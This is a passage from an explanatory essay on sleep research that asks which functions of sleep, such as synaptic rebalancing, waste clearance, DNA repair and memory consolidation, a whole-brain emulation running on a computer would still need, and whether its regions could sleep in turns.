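*Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated the branching ratio from repeated fMRI scans of 26 volunteers and found that it rose from 0.98 to 1.08 over 36 hours awake. Weakening the inhibitory neurons in a computer model reproduced the rise. The rise also fits the fact that lost sleep can bring on seizures in people with epilepsy.

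The starting value means little, because the team chose its threshold for counting activity partly to make the first scan look critical. The rise is more informative, but the study had no rested control group. The rise correlated with how strongly people felt the need to sleep but was largely unrelated to their lapses of attention, so it may not explain why tired people perform badly. There may also be no single distance from the critical point for sleep to restore. *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality* (Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues, 2026) reports several overlapping networks in the visual cortex of awake mice, each at a different distance from that point.

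### Learning the day too well

A learner can also fail by fitting its experience too closely. Suppose a neural network learns to tell dogs from cats using 20 photographs, and all the dogs are on grass. It may learn that grass means dog, get every training picture right, and then mistake a cat on a lawn for a dog. This is called overfitting. The difference between a network's performance on training examples and on new ones is its generalisation gap.

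Engineers reduce overfitting with regularisation, which means discouraging a network from relying on incidental detail. They may add noise to the pictures, or switch off random units during training. They may also penalise large weights by training the network to minimise:

error on the examples + λ · (sum of the squared weights)

A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. The penalty shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each training step, unless training on the examples keeps raising it again. This is close to synaptic downscaling, except that it happens while the network is learning.

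In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed that dreams regularise the brain. Dreams are sparse, distorted versions of waking life, and he thinks this distortion stops the brain from fitting itself too closely to a repetitive day, much as engineers add noise to training pictures to stop an artificial network from fitting them too closely. People who play a new game for hours often dream about it, which fits this idea but also fits almost any theory in which sleep processes recent experience. The analogy with artificial networks is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence that dreaming improves people's ability to generalise.

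Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, make a more precise argument. They propose that consolidation is "predictive forgetting", in which the cortex discards the details of an experience that do not help to predict what happens next. Someone who remembers a restaurant should keep whatever predicts a good meal and lose the lighting. Leaving out some technical factors, the benefit follows from a limit on the generalisation gap:

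gap ≤ √((I + C) / n)

I is the amount of information a memory holds about the experience beyond what helps predict the outcome. C measures the complexity of the system that forms the memories, and n is the number of examples. If C is small, discarding three quarters of this extra information halves the limit on the gap. The gap itself may not halve, because it may already be well below the limit.

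This forgetting is hard to do during learning because the learner does not yet know which details matter. Strict filtering at that stage would also prevent it from recording a one-off event accurately. Fountas and colleagues therefore separate recording from compression. In their simulations, which include language models, compressing stored memories offline improved generalisation. Small networks need this less because they lack the capacity to memorise noise. A human cortex has ample capacity, so a faithful emulation of one probably would too.

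The theory explains why compressing memories offline could be useful, but the simulations do not show that sleeping brains do this. The theory requires only a period without new input, which quiet waking rest might provide.

An overfitted emulation could be hard to spot. It would probably do well on problems like those it had been working on and badly on new ones, so its operators would have to test it on unfamiliar problems and compare it with a rested copy.

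### Simulated networks that become unstable

Some simulated networks break down if they learn continuously. In 2020 Yijing Watkins, Garrett Kenyon and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained a network of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do, to recognise features in images without labels. The network became unstable after long periods of learning. The team tried several kinds of noise as a remedy, and the most effective kind rose and fell slowly, somewhat like the waves of slow-wave sleep.

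*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) reports a similar problem in a network of simulated oscillators. If the network's connections changed while it was working, all the oscillators could synchronize, which destroyed the differences between them that carried information. Stable learning increased by 67% when the network marked the changes during "waking" and made them during an offline phase.

These are small, simplified networks, and sleep is not the only way to keep them stable. Most AI systems avoid the problem because their training software can adjust the whole network at once. A brain has no such central control, but it has many local controls, including the neurons that return to their usual firing rates during waking. A network without any such control tends to fall silent or develop something like epilepsy. If an emulation's designers left these controls out, it might become unstable however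 much it slept, and its operators could mistake the modeling fault for tiredness.

Networks of living neurons are better evidence that the need for sleep can arise without a body. For *In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated*, Saberi-Moghadam, Simi and colleagues (2018) grew cortical neurons in a dish and exposed them to the chemical messengers of waking. The cultures then fired in longer and more frequent bursts, and larger doses had a larger effect, much as staying awake longer leads to deeper sleep. But these cells still had a metabolism, so the experiment cannot show whether learning or chemistry created the need.

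### What would build up in an emulation that never slept?

An emulation with realistic plasticity would probably end its first long day with stronger synapses in many but not all circuits. This is the best-supported prediction because it rests on direct measurements in mice and fish, but it assumes that the emulation has whatever causes the cycle in synaptic strength in animals.

Nobody can say with confidence how far the strengthening would go. The evidence that waking strengthens synapses comes from normal waking and short sleep deprivation, as Nagai, de Vivo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effects of Severe Sleep Disruption on the Synaptic Ultrastructure of Young Mice*. If synapses are 18% smaller after sleep, they are about 22% larger after waking. If they kept growing by 22% a day, they would double in about three and a half days, or five minutes of clock time at a speed factor of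 1,000. Something would probably limit this growth. Jouvet's patient could still remember things and win at cards after months without normal sleep, which is hard to imagine in a brain whose synapses had all reached their ceiling.

A drift towards runaway activity is plausible but less certain, because the evidence comes from a few experiments and the outcome depends on how well the emulation reproduces inhibition. The prediction that memories would keep too much incidental detail is the most speculative, because it comes mainly from theory and artificial networks.

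Operators could check the first prediction without depriving anyone of sleep by adding up the strengths of all the emulation's synapses in the evening and again the next morning, after a normal night. If the total rose by day and fell at night, they would have good reason to expect trouble from skipping sleep. If it stayed level, this reason for sleep would be much weaker, although the emulation might still need sleep for something else.

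## Which functions of sleep would disappear in a computer?

An emulation would probably not need sleep to clear waste or repair DNA, because most models would contain no waste or DNA. It would probably still need some time offline to organise what it had learned. In animals, tiredness seems to come largely from cell chemistry, which many models leave out, so an emulation might need sleep without feeling tired.

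Sleep's functions fall roughly into upkeep, which restores the brain's materials, and computation, which changes the information the brain holds. Software could do most of the upkeep directly. For example, an engineer could refill an emulated cell's energy store overnight without making the emulation forget anything. There is no such shortcut for sorting a day's memories, because resetting every synapse to that morning's strength would erase the day's learning.

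### Adenosine and stored energy

Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP. As they use it, some breaks down into adenosine, which collects outside the cells and makes the neurons that keep the brain awake less active. In 1997, Tarja Porkka-Heiskanen and colleagues kept cats awake for six hours and found that adenosine rose steadily in the basal forebrain, a region that promotes waking, then fell when the cats slept. Caffeine makes people more alert mainly by blocking adenosine's receptors.

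In 1995 Joel Benington and Craig Heller suggested that waking runs down the brain's small reserve of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, and that sleep refills it. Adenosine would then signal that the reserve is low. In later tests, sleep loss lowered glycogen in some rodents but not in others.

Adenosine also doesn't account for all sleep pressure. In 2006 Carlos Blanco-Centurion and colleagues destroyed one group of neurons in the basal forebrain of rats. Adenosine there no longer rose when the team kept the rats awake, but the rats still made up for lost sleep afterwards.

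Nothing like glycogen runs low in a computer. Adenosine would exist in an emulation only if the modellers added it, and they would also have to add whatever makes it rise and fall. If they included adenosine's receptors, because these affect how neurons fire, but left out energy use, adenosine would stay at whatever level they had chosen. The emulation would never become sleepy from this cause if that level was low, but a high level would keep it drowsy however much it slept.

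### Does sleep wash the brain?

The best-known theory of sleep as upkeep is that it washes waste out of the brain. *Sleep drives metabolite clearance from the adult brain* (2013), from Maiken Nedergaard's laboratory at the University of Rochester, reported that the space between brain cells was 60% larger in sleeping or anaesthetised mice than in waking ones. More of the fluid that surrounds the brain flowed through this space. According to *Theoretical analysis of wake/sleep changes in brain solute transport*, the fluid carried away amyloid-β about twice as fast as in waking mice. Amyloid-β is a protein fragment that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. Nedergaard and others call this drainage the glymphatic system.

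*Norepinephrine-mediated slow vasomotion drives glymphatic clearance during sleep* (2025), by Natalie Hauglund, Nedergaard and colleagues, describes a possible pump for fluid in the brain. In mice, noradrenaline rises and falls in slow waves during non-REM sleep. Blood vessels narrow and widen in step with these waves, which moves fluid into the brain. The sleeping pill zolpidem suppressed both the waves and the flow, so a drug can produce sleep while weakening one of its normal functions.

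Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, reached the opposite conclusion. They injected a dye deep in the brains of mice and measured how much of it reached the frontal cortex. They had first tested the dye in a gel, from which it could not escape, and worked out how much should arrive by diffusion alone. Any shortfall in a living brain was due to clearance:

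clearance = 1 − (dye observed / dye expected without clearance)

If 100 units should arrive and only 25 do, the clearance is 75%. Clearance peaked at 70–80% in mice given only a saline injection and was significantly lower in anaesthetised mice. It was also lower in sleeping mice than in waking ones.

The two laboratories might have seen the same thing and explained it differently. The earlier team put dye in the fluid around the brain and found that more of it entered the tissue during sleep. Miao and colleagues point out that the amount of dye in the tissue depends on how fast it leaves as well as how fast it arrives, so a larger amount could mean that dye was entering faster or leaving more slowly.

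Nedergaard called the new study "misleading" in The Transmitter's *New method reignites controversy over brain clearance during sleep*. She objected, among other things, that the sleeping mice were recovering from being kept awake for five hours, so their sleep was not natural. Jonathan Kipnis of Washington University added that a needle damages brain tissue and that injecting fluid raises the pressure inside the skull. Jason Rihel of University College London, who worked on neither study, agreed that such concerns are valid but found the modelling of diffusion compelling. The dye molecules were also much smaller than many waste molecules, which may behave differently.

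Evidence from people favours the original theory. *Modifiable glymphatic-related brain clearance physiology in humans* (Wrzesień, Pobozy and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised experiment in which 39 people had more amyloid-β and tau, another brain protein, in their blood after a night's sleep than after a night awake. Total sleep deprivation also slowed the removal of a tracer injected into the spinal fluid. The blood test is less direct than the tracer, because protein levels in blood also depend on how much of the proteins the brain produces and how quickly the body breaks them down.

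Sleep probably helps clear at least some substances from the human brain. But no human study has shown that a change in clearance makes anyone think or feel better, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of sleep comes from clearance.

An emulation would have no waste to clear, whichever laboratory is right. A detailed one might reproduce the slow waves of noradrenaline, but it would have no blood vessels for them to squeeze. The dispute matters only for estimating how much of the human need for sleep would disappear in a computer. If clearing waste is the main function of sleep, most of that need might disappear.

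### Broken DNA

Active neurons break their DNA, and sleep seems to help them repair it. In 2019 David Zada and colleagues reported that DNA breaks accumulated in the neurons of zebrafish larvae during waking and decreased during sleep. Chromosomes in the neurons also moved more during sleep, which may help with repair.

Two years later the team found that PARP1, a protein that detects broken DNA, may link the damage to sleepiness. PARP1 promoted sleep in zebrafish and mice, and a drug that blocked it reduced the repair that normally happens during sleep. But PARP1 also helps start the repair, so the drug might have reduced repair even if it had not affected sleep.

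DNA repair is the clearest case of a sleep function that a computer would not need. The DNA in an emulation would be at most a set of numbers, and nobody would have a reason to make those numbers decay. Neurons use their genes to build proteins, so a very detailed model might include which genes are active, but it could still leave out DNA breaks.

### Two dozen neurons in a fly

The most complete account of where sleep pressure comes from concerns about two dozen neurons in the fruit fly. By switching these neurons on, researchers can make a fly sleep, and by switching them off they can stop it catching up on lost sleep, according to *Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep*. Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, explain how staying awake makes the neurons more active:

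1. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, pass electrons from food along a chain to oxygen and use the energy to make ATP.
2. While the fly is awake, dopamine keeps the sleep neurons quiet. They use little ATP, so their supply fills up and electrons collect in the chain.
3. Some electrons leak out and react with oxygen, producing the same kind of unstable molecules that damaged the guts of sleepless flies. In these neurons they damage the fats in cell membranes.
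4. Fragments of the damaged fats react with part of a potassium channel, which makes the neuron fire more readily. Once the neurons fire enough, the fly falls asleep.

In flies kept awake overnight, the neurons held about 20% more ATP than in rested flies. These cells apparently promote sleep when they have too much energy, whereas Benington and Heller proposed that low energy triggers sleep. Both could be right, because most neurons are highly active during waking while these ones are idle.

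The team tested the account by changing the supply of electrons or the demand for them. When they made the neurons' mitochondria waste energy, the flies slept less. When they powered the mitochondria with light, which left a surplus of electrons from food, the flies slept more. They also broke the mitochondria in these neurons into smaller pieces, and the flies no longer made up for lost sleep. The same treatment had no effect on sleep in two other types of neuron.

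Nobody has shown that human sleep pressure works this way. If it does, an emulation would have no sleep pressure unless the modellers included mitochondria. A wiring diagram of the fly's brain shows the sleep neurons and their connections, but not the chemical reaction that makes them fire. A model built from the diagram alone would therefore include the circuit for falling asleep but not the reaction that activates it.

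### How much chemistry would an emulation contain?

Most of today's brain models could not get tired. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neuromodulation, the slow signalling by chemicals such as noradrenaline and dopamine, as "still largely omitted from models". This is partly because researchers have sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the brain's hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and the electron microscopes that map its wiring reveal little about its molecules. The role of glia, which include the astrocytes that store the brain's glycogen, is also poorly understood.

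In the simplest common model neuron, only the voltage changes, and it returns to its resting level within a fraction of a second. After 16 hours of work, the neuron is exactly as it was in the morning, except that its synapses will have changed if they can learn.

Zanichelli and colleagues would not call such a model an emulation, because their minimum standard includes interacting neuromodulators and full plasticity. But none of their seven scales covers energy, waste or DNA. An emulation could therefore meet the standard if it had synapses that change all day but no metabolism to make it sleepy.

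It might still enter states that look like sleep. Nechyporenko, Ashwin and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2025), in *A Dynamical Blueprint for Brain State Organization*, study how networks switch between sustained firing and near silence, as the cortex does in slow-wave sleep. One of their models, in its simplest form, describes the activity of excitatory neurons, E, like this:

rate of change of E = −E + F(aE − bI + P)

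I is the activity of inhibitory neurons, P is outside input, and a and b are connection strengths. F is an S-shaped curve, so activity rises quickly and then levels off. A similar equation describes I. When inhibition is strong, the network stays quiet. More outside input makes it alternate between high and low activity, and if inhibition then weakens, it stays in the high state. Astrocytes can shift this balance.

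A network can therefore switch states without adenosine or mitochondria. If learning or a modelling error changed the balance between excitation and inhibition, an emulation might enter a sleep-like rhythm while working. But the equations contain nothing that builds up over a day, so they cannot explain why a brain becomes tired.

The table compares a coarse emulation, which has accurate wiring, simple neurons, and synapses that learn, with a detailed one that also models chemistry inside neurons and glia. The last three columns are inferences.

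| Function | Physical variable | Coarse emulation | Detailed emulation | Likely result of skipping sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring energy | Adenosine, ATP, glycogen | Absent | Present if energy use is modelled | Sleepiness in the detailed one only |
| Clearing waste | Amyloid-β, tau, fluid flow | Absent | Probably absent | None |
| Repairing DNA | Breaks in DNA | Absent | Probably absent | None |
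| Limiting mitochondrial stress | Leaked electrons, damaged fats | Absent | Possibly present | Sleepiness, if human brains resemble flies' |
| Rebalancing synapses | Strength of connections | Present | Present | Gradual strengthening in some circuits |
| Storing memories | Replay and synaptic change | Present if the rhythms are right | Present | Poorer memory, unless quiet rest is enough |

### Could engineers simply remove the need?

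One could argue that the need for sleep is almost entirely metabolic, so a mind without a metabolism would need hardly any. Some evidence supports this. Mammal species that use more oxygen per gram of body weight tend to sleep longer each day. People with mitochondrial disease often feel overwhelmingly tired, even when their muscles are not the cause. Jellyfish have a sleep-like state despite having no brain and presumably few memories to organise. Sarnataro and colleagues suggest that sleep may be an "inescapable consequence of aerobic metabolism", the use of oxygen to release energy.

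*Is glymphatic clearance the secret to restorative sleep* also argues that something other than the activity of neurons must help make sleep restorative, because slow waves don't reliably indicate how deeply people think they slept or how well they feel afterwards. This argument is weaker, because electrodes on the scalp miss most of what neurons do, and how rested people feel is a poor measure of how well they have recovered.

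Even if sleep began as a metabolic necessity, it may now have other functions. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, but a bird in a heated room still needs them to fly. Once animals were spending hours a day cut off from their surroundings, other functions could have evolved to use those hours, such as replaying memories. Sarnataro and colleagues themselves think that sleep has probably acquired functions of this kind. In their data, sleep loss changed the activity of two main groups of genes in the sleep neurons, one of which was involved in synapses.

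The evidence for the metabolic view is also mostly about what makes animals sleep rather than what sleep does for them. Hunger, similarly, depends partly on hormones from the gut and fat, but a person who takes a drug that blocks those hormones still needs food. The metabolic view may well explain most of the pressure to sleep while being wrong about much of why animals need it.

An engineer could remove the metabolic part by leaving it out of the emulation or by holding each chemical at its morning level. This would be safe for a chemical with no other function, but many have several. Adenosine, for example, also seems to help weaken synapses, so without it a scheduled eight hours of sleep might look normal but fail to rebalance the emulation's connections.

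### A mind that needs sleep but never feels tired

The most serious risk of leaving chemistry out of an emulation is probably that this could remove the feeling of tiredness but not the changes that cause it. Nobody has an emulation to test, so this is an inference from animals and from how models work.

In a living brain, sleepiness indirectly reflects the state of the synapses. Adenosine rises because cells use energy, and synapses strengthen because the animal learns. Both happen during waking, so an animal that sleeps when adenosine is high will usually also sleep when its synapses need it. In an emulation, adenosine could fail to track the synapses' need for sleep. The synapses would keep changing, because the mind could not learn otherwise, while adenosine stayed level or did not exist.

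The fly experiments show how easily this could happen. Sarnataro and colleagues changed the mitochondria in about two dozen of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons, and the flies stopped making up for lost sleep, even though the rest of the brain had still been awake all night. The experiments measured how much the flies slept, so they do not show whether the lost sleep harmed the other neurons.

Engineers might cause the problem by suppressing adenosine or by leaving it out to save computing time, but a simple programming error could also cause it. If the software updated slow-changing chemicals by the outside clock, then at a speed factor of 1,000 a 16-hour subjective day would add only as much sleep pressure as 58 seconds awake normally would. The emulation would seem healthy for the first few days.

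People on short sleep also underestimate how impaired they are, but they are partly protected because staying awake gets harder until they fall asleep against their will. The Chicago laboratory needed a machine to keep its rats awake. An emulation with no sleep pressure would stay awake without one and would have no reason to ask for rest. If its memory or judgment got worse, it might honestly blame a hard problem or a bad idea.

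Removing the signal might also remove some of the harm. Adenosine quietens neurons directly, and caffeine improves tired people's reaction times as well as how they feel. An emulation without adenosine could therefore have fewer lapses of attention than a tired person, and might work better for a while. Operators could easily take this as proof that it did not need sleep, even if its synapses were still drifting.

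The opposite mistake would be much less serious. If an emulation felt sleepy for no good reason, its operators would waste up to a third of their computing on sleep, and it would have to put up with being tired. Until somebody shows that the underlying changes are harmless, keeping the signal or replacing it with an alarm based on the synapses would be safer.

Operators could also test how much of the harm comes from the signal by starting two copies from a rested snapshot and keeping both awake for 36 subjective hours, which would take just over two minutes of clock time at a speed factor of 1,000. One copy's adenosine would rise as usual, while the other's would stay at its morning level. If the second copy felt fine but learned as badly as the first, suppressing tiredness would be dangerous. If it did as well as a rested copy, the signal was probably causing most of the harm, at least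 over a day and a half.

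## Can part of a brain sleep while the rest works?

Dolphins, seals and many birds can sleep with one half of the brain while the other half stays awake. In tired people and rats, small groups of neurons also seem to fall asleep briefly during waking, but this happens without warning, and mistakes tend to follow. An emulation that still needed sleep could in principle sleep one region at a time and work without stopping. However, this would not reduce the computing needed, and the emulation would probably be impaired for much of its day.

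### Half a brain at a time

In one-hemisphere sleep, slow waves appear on one side of the brain while the other side looks awake. Each side seems to have its own need for sleep. *Functional implications of sleeping little in the wild* (Rattenborg, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers prevented deep sleep in just one hemisphere of bottlenose dolphins' brains. That hemisphere fell asleep more often during the experiment and usually gained more deep sleep afterwards. This suggests that sleep does more than save the animal energy, because otherwise the other hemisphere could have made up the loss just as well.

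In *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption*, Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues (2012) tested how long dolphins can keep watch. They put a dolphin in a floating pen in San Diego Bay, surrounded by eight devices that could return false echoes of its clicks, as if from an object at least 98 metres away. Every 2 to 30 minutes, one device returned these echoes for two minutes. The dolphin earned fish if it noticed them and pressed a paddle in that time.

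In three five-day sessions, one dolphin found at least 96% of the targets and the other found 75–86%. Both tended to miss more targets as a session went on, but this decline was smaller by the third session. The better dolphin then worked for 15 days with almost perfect scores and no significant decline. This test was planned to last 30 days, but a winter storm ended it early.

The team did not record brain activity, so it could only assume that the dolphins slept with one hemisphere at a time. Each dolphin had two minutes to respond, so it could have dozed briefly with its whole brain and still found the target. Dolphins may also be less alert during one-hemisphere sleep than this result suggests, since *Is Sleep Essential?* cites brief reports that they respond less, or not at all, during the circular swimming that accompanies it.

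When Oleg Lyamin and colleagues kept northern fur seals in seawater for two weeks, the seals got slow-wave sleep every day, largely with one hemisphere at a time, but lost most of their REM sleep. They did not make up for it with extra REM sleep back on land, according to *The missing cost of ecological sleep loss* (Lesku and Rattenborg, 2022). *Eye state asymmetry during aquatic unihemispheric slow wave sleep*, apparently from the same experiment, describes four captive seals in an indoor pool, so wild seals may behave differently. Wild seals do also sleep with one hemisphere at a time, at some risk. Rattenborg reports that hunters in canoes used to look for seals floating in their half-asleep posture because they were easier to approach than fully awake seals.

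Great frigatebirds cannot safely rest on water, so at sea they must sleep in flight or go without sleep. In *Evidence that birds sleep in mid-flight*, Rattenborg, Voirin and colleagues (2016) recorded the brain waves of 14 females on flights of up to ten days. The birds slept for only about 41 minutes a day, in bouts that averaged 11 seconds. Both hemispheres slept at the same time during more than a quarter of their slow-wave sleep, so the birds evidently could stay in the air without keeping half the brain awake. When one hemisphere slept more deeply than the other, the birds usually seemed to keep open the eye facing the direction of the turn.

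The birds slept very little in flight, which suggests that half a brain wasn't enough for everything they had to do. If it had been, they could have slept much longer, one side at a time. *Local Aspects of Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep* also concludes that partly awake states don't meet all of a flying bird's needs.

Nesting chinstrap penguins have to guard their eggs against predators and put up with aggressive neighbours. Paul-Antoine Libourel and colleagues reported in 2023 that the penguins sleep more than 10,000 times a day, for about four seconds at a time, which adds up to between 11.5 and 12 hours of slow-wave sleep in each hemisphere. They lose long, unbroken sleep without losing total sleep time. Rattenborg leaves open whether four seconds is long enough to restore anything.

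| Animal | What it gives up | Does it repay the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Sleeping with the whole brain at once, and apparently REM sleep | A hemisphere deprived of deep sleep usually makes it up; nobody measured sleep after the 15-day task |
| Fur seal in seawater | Most REM sleep | No sign of it over the following days on land |
| Frigatebird in flight | More than 90% of its sleep | Partly, with deeper sleep after landing; whether fully is unknown |
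| Nesting penguin | Unbroken sleep | The total is already large; the value of such short sleeps is unknown |

Animals that have a choice also seem to prefer whole-brain sleep to partial sleep. Mallards at the edge of a group keep the outward-facing eye open, but those with neighbours on both sides prefer to sleep with both hemispheres. Jackdaws that badly need sleep become less watchful and sleep equally deeply in both hemispheres, which Rattenborg describes as more efficient.

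### When small groups of neurons drop out

In *Local sleep in awake rats*, Vyazovskiy, Olcese and colleagues (2011) looked in waking animals for the brief silences of neurons seen in slow-wave sleep. They kept 11 rats awake for four hours of their normal sleep period by giving them new objects to explore. Neurons in the frontal cortex fell silent together 58% more often in the last hour than in the first. The silences lasted about 80 milliseconds, and when the team recorded from two areas of cortex, about four in five occurred in only one of them. The rats' eyes were open, and their overall brain waves were those of an awake animal.

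Some of the rats were also learning to reach for a sugar pellet. They succeeded in 26% of attempts made just after the neurons fell silent, and in 42% of other attempts. This difference appeared for silences in the frontal area, which helps control reaching, but not for those in the parietal area further back. The match between the silent region and the failed task is good evidence that the silences cause errors, though a brief drop in arousal could cause both.

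*Selective neuronal lapses precede human cognitive lapses following sleep deprivation* (Nir, Andrillon and colleagues, 2017) found something similar in 12 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients looked at pictures and pressed a button to show whether each was a face. Neurons that responded to the picture did so 17% more weakly and 27 milliseconds later on the patients' slowest correct answers than on their fastest. Neighbouring neurons that did not respond to the picture fired about as usual, so the region as a whole had not gone quiet.

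Only four of the patients did the task after a night awake, and the team recorded too few neurons at each site to tell whether any group had fallen silent. Other human studies record from the scalp, where researchers cannot detect these silences, so they look for the slow waves that usually accompany them. *Does the Mind Wander When the Brain Takes a Break?* notes that researchers disagree about which frequencies to count. *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves* (Andrillon, Burns and colleagues, 2021) used this method and found that local slow waves preceded people's reports that their minds had wandered or gone blank.

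### Sleepy frontal regions and bad behaviour

Local sleep might also explain some failures of self-control. *Emotion Regulation Failures Are Preceded by Local Increases in Sleep-like Activity* (2021), by Giulia Avvenuti and colleagues, describes 20 adults who sometimes tried to suppress their emotions and sometimes expressed them freely. Shortly before an emotion showed on the face of someone trying to hide it, slow activity increased in several brain regions that help suppress emotion. It did not increase before emotions that participants expressed freely.

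The link with lost sleep is weaker. People who had slept less the night before failed more often, but their frontal regions did not show significantly more sleep-like activity during the failures (p = 0.09). If the explanation is right, it might help account for the conflicting brain-scan results on emotion in sleep-deprived people, since fMRI could miss very brief events.

Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, produced similar activity without depriving anyone of sleep. They gave people about 45 minutes of tasks that required self-control, or similar tasks that did not. Slow activity over the front of the brain increased more in the self-control group. Everyone then played games for money, including one in which players choose whether to share something peacefully or try to seize it. In a first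 experiment with 44 people, 41% of the self-control group chose peace, compared with 86% of the comparison group.

In a second experiment with 403 people, participants were also more aggressive after the self-control tasks. In another game, they were less likely to punish players who had failed to contribute and more likely to punish someone at random. Their choices in several other games, including how much money they gave away, did not change. The team suggests that ego-depletion experiments have often failed to replicate because their tasks last only about ten minutes, which may be too short to tire the frontal cortex.

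This is plausible, but the experiments do not show that the sleep-like activity caused the aggression. They also lacked an equally tiring comparison task that required other abilities, so general mental fatigue may have contributed.

The two groups reported similar sleepiness, fatigue and mood, so an emulation with the same weakness might become more hostile without feeling any different. At a speed factor of 1,000, 45 minutes of hard self-control takes 2.7 seconds of clock time. Software could monitor for this by counting silences in the regions a task depends on. It would have to compare the count with a rested snapshot's, because rested rats have some silences too.

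### How would an emulation take turns?

Putting one region to sleep may be relatively easy. *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues, 2025) describes slow waves as the cortex's default activity, which appears even in cortical slices in a dish. In some of the models it reviews, researchers can switch a network between sleep-like and wake-like activity just by changing how quickly its neurons tire while firing.

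Seals can sleep with one hemisphere while the other stays awake. Deboer (2026), in *Global and Regional Vigilance*, reports that the waking hemisphere releases more acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that helps keep the cortex awake. Deboer thinks structures deep in the brain control this kind of local sleep, in which two regions are in different states. They may not control the other kind, in which the whole cortex is asleep but the parts that worked hardest sleep most deeply. An engineer could perhaps imitate the seals by lowering simulated acetylcholine in one region at a time.

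Suppose every region needs eight hours of sleep a day. The table shows what happens if the regions take turns without overlapping.

| Schedule | Hours with whole brain awake | Hours with part asleep | Hours with whole brain asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sleep | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Two halves in turn | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Three thirds in turn | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The computer simulates the whole brain for 24 hours in every case, so rotation saves no computing. If an hour of work with part of the brain asleep is worth a fraction v of a fully awake hour, then sleeping in halves produces more work than ordinary sleep only if:

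8 + 16v > 16, so v > 1/2

For thirds, v has to exceed 2/3. A half-asleep emulation would therefore have to do more than half as much useful work as a fully awake one. This seems unlikely for a researcher. In most people, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, so an emulation with its left hemisphere asleep might be unable to read a paper or explain an idea.

### What regions cannot do alone

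Rebalancing synapses is probably the function of sleep best suited to letting parts of the brain sleep in turn, because the parts of the cortex that work hardest also sleep most deeply. But in mice, synapses seem to weaken only when noradrenaline falls, and Deboer cites recordings from seals in which noradrenaline release did not differ between the sleeping and waking hemispheres. If noradrenaline stays fairly high in both hemispheres, one-hemisphere sleep may rebalance synapses less than ordinary sleep does.

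Memory storage would be harder to divide, because replay depends on precise timing between the hippocampus, thalamus and cortex. A memory may also involve sights, sounds and words in widely separated regions, which would never be asleep together if each took its own turn. Dolphins may avoid part of this problem by sleeping in large units. *Partial sleep in the context of augmentation of brain function* reports that all the areas recorded within one dolphin hemisphere fall asleep and wake together. Each hemisphere also has its own hippocampus and thalamus, so having an emulation's hemispheres take turns sleeping would be safer than having small regions do so, despite the problem with language.

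A brain whose parts sleep in turns might get no REM sleep. Seals in water mostly go without it, and researchers have not observed it in dolphins. The seals did not catch up on REM sleep afterwards, but this does not show that a human mind could do without it.

### When neighbours are in different states

Brain regions constantly exchange signals, so a sleeping region would probably affect those still awake. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues explain that the silent periods in slow waves interrupt communication between cortical areas. Slow waves can also appear in awake people in the tissue around a brain injury, apparently because it has lost some of its usual input. An emulated region might similarly drift towards sleep if the regions that normally excite it were asleep. Engineers could give it extra excitation to keep it awake, but too much might cause something like a seizure.

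The sleeping region would also send synchronised bursts to its neighbours, including fragments of replayed memories. A waking region might process these memories as if the events were happening now. This is speculative, but it would be a serious fault in a mind whose operators relied on its judgment.

There is better evidence that communication between regions matters. *An altered balance of integrated and segregated brain activity* describes fMRI scans of 20 volunteers. After a night awake, coordination within brain networks increased relative to coordination between them. The size of this shift was closely related to how badly people performed, and performance recovered as a nap reversed the shift. Having regions sleep in rotation might create some of the same imbalance.

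Part of a human brain can sleep while another part is awake, but the known examples are not encouraging. During sleepwalking, parts of the cortex are probably awake while the rest sleeps. In epilepsy patients without sleep disorders, electrodes have recorded brief waking activity in some areas while the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, was deeply asleep. A person in this condition might be able to move but not make sensible decisions.

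The closest human parallel to a dolphin's sleep occurs on a person's first night in a sleep laboratory, when one hemisphere sleeps less deeply than the other, perhaps because the place is unfamiliar. Both hemispheres are still asleep, though, and the person is not trying to work. None of these cases shows that someone can think well while part of the brain sleeps, and the rats' missed pellets suggest that even very short silences can do harm.

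A fast emulation would also have little reason to take the risk. Dolphins have to surface for air and frigatebirds have to stay above the water, so neither can be fully asleep for eight hours at a time. At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation could get eight hours of whole-brain sleep in 28.8 seconds of clock time, and its operators could pause its virtual surroundings until it woke. Rotating sleep between parts of the brain would make more sense for an emulation that ran at normal speed and had to watch something continuously, but two emulations could do that job in shifts, each fully awake while on duty.

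## Can the need for sleep be reduced?

A few people seem to live well on four to six hours of sleep a night, and drugs can keep ordinary people alert through a night without sleep. Neither shows that a brain can complete the functions of sleep in less time. The gene variants linked to short sleep seem to make little difference in the general population, and the drugs restore alertness more reliably than judgment.

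### Families who sleep less

People with familial natural short sleep sleep four to six hours a night, feel rested, and show no obvious harm. Because the trait runs in families, geneticists can look for a rare variant that the short sleepers carry and their other relatives lack. *Recent advances in understanding the genetics of sleep* explains that such variants often have large effects, which makes them easier to study in flies and mice.

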